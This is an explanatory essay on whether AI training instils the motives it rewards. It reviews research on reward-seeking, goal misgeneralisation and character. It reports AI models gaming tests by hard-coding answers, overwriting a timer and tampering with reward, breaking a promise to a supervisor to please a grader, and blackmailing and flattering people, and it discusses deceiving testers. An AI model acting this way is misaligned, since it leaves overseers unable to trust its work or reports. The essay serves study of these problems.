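AI developers come closer than parents do to writing down exactly what they hope an agent will care about and adjusting the agent until it behaves accordingly. They can express an objective as a program that scores what a system does, and use the scores to change the system repeatedly. If an objective could become an agent's motive just by shaping the agent, we might expect it to happen in AI training.

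Nobody can observe a motive in an AI system directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour, as psychologists did with the rats. When they say that a system "wants" something, they usually mean that wanting it would explain what the system does in many situations, including ones that weren't in its training. They needn't suppose that the system feels anything.

### The coin at the end of the level

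In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, and a program gives the result a numerical score called the reward. A training algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the system so that whatever scored well becomes more likely in similar situations. The system doesn't receive the reward as a dog receives a biscuit, and it may have no information about it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game. They rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

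The scores couldn't have prevented this. As long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, an agent that heads for the coin, one that heads right, and one that understands the scoring and seeks the reward itself will all do equally well. We can tell them apart only by changing the game, for instance by moving the coin or adding a button that gives reward without any coin.

| What the agent is after | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in the middle | Reward button, no coin |
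|---|---|---|---|
| The right-hand end | Gets the coin | Runs past the coin | Ignores the button |
| The coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Ignores the button |
| The reward | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Presses the button |

Langosco's agent behaved as the first row describes. Its developers successfully trained it on an exact objective, but it acquired a different disposition that had always produced the same outcome during training.

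### Turner on reward

Many AI researchers have nevertheless assumed that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this assumption is wrong about what the trained system is trying to do. He had written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and had made the same assumption himself.

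In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been processing information about rubbish just before each press, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, since training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek reward. A clever robot that cares about clearing up rubbish might even avoid the button, because it can predict that pressing it would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor. Similarly, someone who loves her dog has a reason to avoid a drug that would make her stop looking after it.

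Turner argued that training favours anything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it favours the pursuit of reward. He was answering the objection that training ought to favour systems that pursue reward, since it favours whatever earns the most reward. If the coin is the only red thing in the game, for example, training also favours agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but few people want to pass on as many genes as they can.

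Mathematicians have proved that certain learning methods must eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner answered that these proofs don't apply to real agents, because the methods have to explore far more than a real agent could. A robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon destroy itself. If people learned this way, they would all end up crossing the world to take cocaine.

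Turner also denied that reward is a utility function, because reward changes what the agent tends to do rather than ranking outcomes. When training stops, the rewards usually stop too, but the system keeps the tendencies they produced. Hutcheson could have accepted this, because on Turner's account the objective influences the agent only by giving it dispositions.

This is a strong argument against assuming that trained systems pursue reward, but it doesn't show that they never will, and Turner didn't claim that it did. He imagined someone who thinks, while eating a pizza, about how rewarding it will be. If the pizza then produces reward in his brain, he may become more likely to do things *because* he expects them to be rewarding. So whether a system comes to pursue reward depends partly on whether it already has thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

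### Cheating on the tests

Language models do have something like such thoughts, because before any reinforcement learning they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about how people train AI systems. Turner later said that he hadn't properly understood this in 2022, when he was mostly thinking of robots.

Thinking about reward might also help a capable system with almost every task. Suppose developers train a model on 100 kinds of task. A trick for sorting lists may help with only one of them, but considering what the developers will check could help with all 100, so training would have many more chances to strengthen that habit. Training would strengthen it only if the model sometimes considered this to begin with, and if doing so led to more reward than getting better at each task.

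By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks. For example, if the tests checked only a few cases, a model might write the answers to those cases into its code instead of solving the problem. People call this reward hacking, and some concluded from it that reward had become the models' goal after all.

Turner replied at the end of 2025 that "reward hacking" covers both finding an unintended way to satisfy the instructions, such as writing in the answers, and trying to get reward for its own sake, perhaps by altering the program that calculates it. He thought nearly all observed cases were of the first kind. Anthropic gradually trained one of its Claude models towards tampering with its own reward, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that reinforcement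 learning won't produce it spontaneously.

His distinction is reasonable but hard to apply. One model, told to make a calculation run faster, overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Whether the model gamed the task or tampered with its reward depends on whether we count the timer as part of the reward. Even if a model doesn't care about reward, it may be trying to complete "the task" in the sense of passing the tests by any available method, and its developers would then have nearly as much reason to worry.

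### Several motives, one score

The behavioural selection model is a general way of thinking about this problem. It treats a motive as a pattern in the system that leads to certain behaviour, and predicts that motives will tend to survive training if they lead to behaviour that training rewards. Several very different motives can pass this test. Suppose a coding assistant earns reward for programs that work. It might have any of these motives:

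- It wants its users to have working programs.
- It wants a high score.
- It wants developers to keep it and put it to use, so that it can later pursue some other goal.
- It has a collection of narrower aims, such as making error messages disappear, which together happen to score well.

As long as the grader, the process that scores the assistant's work, can spot every fault, the assistant may write the same programs whichever motive it has, so we can't tell from the scores which one it has. The differences might appear only when nobody checks its work or when it gets a chance to change the scores.

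Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that other, similar motives are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the present task. For example, a system might want to be the version that developers release, and accept a low score today if that made its release more likely.

The model can be used to work out which motives could survive training, but not which ones a particular system has. It also leaves out changes that don't come from training. People's motives depend heavily on culture and on reflection about what matters to them, as well as on what helped their ancestors reproduce. AI systems that remember more and communicate with one another may likewise change in ways that their training scores wouldn't predict.

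### Changing beliefs about the grader

If we suspected that Ada gave to the malaria charity only to impress her colleague, we could test this by convincing her that he preferred donkey charities and seeing where her money went. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a study in which they ran a similar test on language models.

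Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They didn't rely on telling models what the grader liked, because a model might not believe them or might recognise a test. When they did tell models that users and graders wanted different things, one model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that.

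Instead, they wrote a large collection of invented news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and trained the models further on those. The procedure for one feature of programming style was as follows:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. The first copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, while the developers prefer ordinary loops.
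3. The second copy learned the reverse.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate minus the second copy's. For instance, if the first used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developers' preference instead would have a negative gap.

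It matters that the grader's preference conflicts with somebody else's. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might start using list comprehensions because it inferred that users liked them too, or just because it had been reading about them. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicts with the user's or with a fictional European law.

Højmark and colleagues tested several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

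They then tested whether the model would keep a promise, which is more serious than programming style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

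| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader even when the documents described the grader as more scrupulous than OpenAI's leadership. Its 87% rate of breaking promises was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It may already have assumed that graders reward finishing the task, in which case only the opposite belief would have changed its behavior much.

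The researchers also tested their method on models whose tendencies they knew more about. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and that version favoured the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which fitted Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

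This is better evidence about motives than a model's remarks about graders. The o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts from one set of tests but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted to satisfy graders without mentioning them. However, the o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Reward-seeking can also depend on the situation. A model may think about graders when a task resembles its training but not when someone asks it for a recipe.

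The study doesn't settle Turner's question either, because its definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else. For example, a model might treat the grader as evidence of what its developers really want, as an employee may learn more about a company's priorities from the bonus scheme than from the chief executive's speeches. The late checkpoint clearly responded to what it thought the grader rewarded, but this doesn't show whether it had an intrinsic desire for reward.

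### From health advice to honest programming

Developers could respond by rewarding the dispositions they want, as well as the results. This helps only if good behaviour carries over to situations the developers didn't think of. Earlier research found that bad behaviour can carry over. For example, models trained to write insecure programs also began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and later training strengthens one of them. If so, a few bad examples might strengthen a bad character, and good examples might strengthen a good one in the same way.

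In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. They wrote conversations that called for these traits in 12 areas, such as law, education and health. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the model was rewarded for showing the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of ordinary training.

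The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average lead across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In one example, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine without a doctor's help and asks only for calm films to watch. The comparison model recommends films. The first model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to get medical advice, and suggests *Paddington 2* if the user is already stopping under supervision.

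In a stricter test, the extra conversations were all about health, and the model learned about giving careful medical advice. It still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The conversations alone don't explain the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement on the evaluations they checked when they used the same conversations from all 12 areas but rewarded only general helpfulness. The model with the extra traits refused requests more often than the other model, in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%, and in 23.9% of the safety evaluations compared with 13.2%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

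The new tendencies were also fairly hard to remove. Telling the comparison model to act as a bad medical adviser cut its average score on five health and mental health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The same instruction cut the score of the model with the new tendencies from 0.455 to about 0.336.

These results suggest that training can produce a broad disposition as well as a set of separate habits. But a model that had learned to look for whatever a grader might approve of would also do well on many of the evaluations. Sixteen of them partly address this by using material from real conversations, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The model with the extra traits did better on 14 of those 16, but by only 3.6 points on average, so some of its larger advantage on the other evaluations may have depended on recognising tests. Changing the model's beliefs about what graders reward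 would be a good way to check this.

### A consequentialist chatbot

Philosophers have tried to give a model a particular ethical outlook in a similar way. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then wrote four "constitutions", or sets of principles: one consequentialist, one Kantian, one Aristotelian, and one requiring the model to be subordinate to human beings.

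A second model rewrote unsafe answers to fit one of the constitutions, and the small model learned from these examples without any reward. The researchers trained some versions on answers to many kinds of harmful request and others on only one kind, either harassment or illegal acts. They then tested the versions trained on one kind with requests of other kinds.

Every version became much safer in general. Even the worst of the narrowly trained ones gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. But the best constitution sometimes depended on how broad the training was. The Aristotelian version was safest after training on many kinds of request, while the consequentialist version was safest after training only on harassment.

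The researchers also asked each version whether it would say things like "I believe in always following a precise set of rules". The consequentialist versions became more inclined to agree with utilitarian statements and less with Kantian ones, and the Kantian versions did the opposite. So a few hundred answers about harassment could affect what a model said about ethics in general. The results were less clear for the other two constitutions. The original model already tended to agree with Aristotelian statements, and the subordinate versions often hedged.

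This shows that a model can learn a consistent way of talking about ethics from a narrow set of examples, but not that the consequentialist version was trying to bring about the best outcome. Ada would also agree that outcomes matter, but she kept her £1,000. To test the model's motive, Del Pinal and colleagues would need to give it a task, then change which action had the best results and see whether its behaviour changed too.

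### Tendencies without character

Marzieh Zare, a psychologist, thinks that even a model with reliable good tendencies would lack character in Aristotle's sense. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that language models have internal states that work somewhat like emotions. When researchers altered such states in one Claude model, its rates of cheating, blackmail and flattery changed. Zare doesn't infer that the model felt anything, and argues that character requires three further things:

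- *Stakes of its own.* Something must matter to the system's ability to keep going. A robot's flat battery stops it whether or not it pays attention, but a model can ignore a sentence telling it that its battery is flat.
- *A continuing history.* The system must be changed by what it has been through, and not merely be able to look it up. A person becomes brave by facing frightening things, not by reading her old diary.
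- *A lasting sense of itself.* Its values must belong to a self that persists, and not be instructions that the next user can replace.

Zare cites research in which the values language models expressed became less stable as conversations got longer. This supports the view that present models hold their values less firmly than people of settled character do. It is less clear that character needs all three conditions. A woman with severe amnesia may remain kind even though she can't add to her history. Zare could answer that the woman's earlier life formed her kindness, but a model's training also formed its tendencies before the conversation began. Zare admits that the conditions rest on argument and that nobody has demonstrated them.

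A model can have a standing disposition, such as a lasting tendency to cheat whenever the tests are weak, without having character in this demanding sense. But a model, like Aristotle's beginner, can also behave well without having a good disposition. Zare points out that the same acceptable answer can come from a stable value, a habit of spotting tests, or a strategy of deceiving the testers.

Zare suggests a way to look for the difference. Researchers could temporarily disturb a model's internal states and check whether it went back to behaving well afterwards without a reminder. They would compare it with a model that passed the same ordinary tests but had only received instructions to behave well. If both recovered equally well, the experiment wouldn't have found a deeper disposition in either. A model could also return just as reliably to bad behaviour, so researchers would still have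 to judge whether the disposition they found was good.
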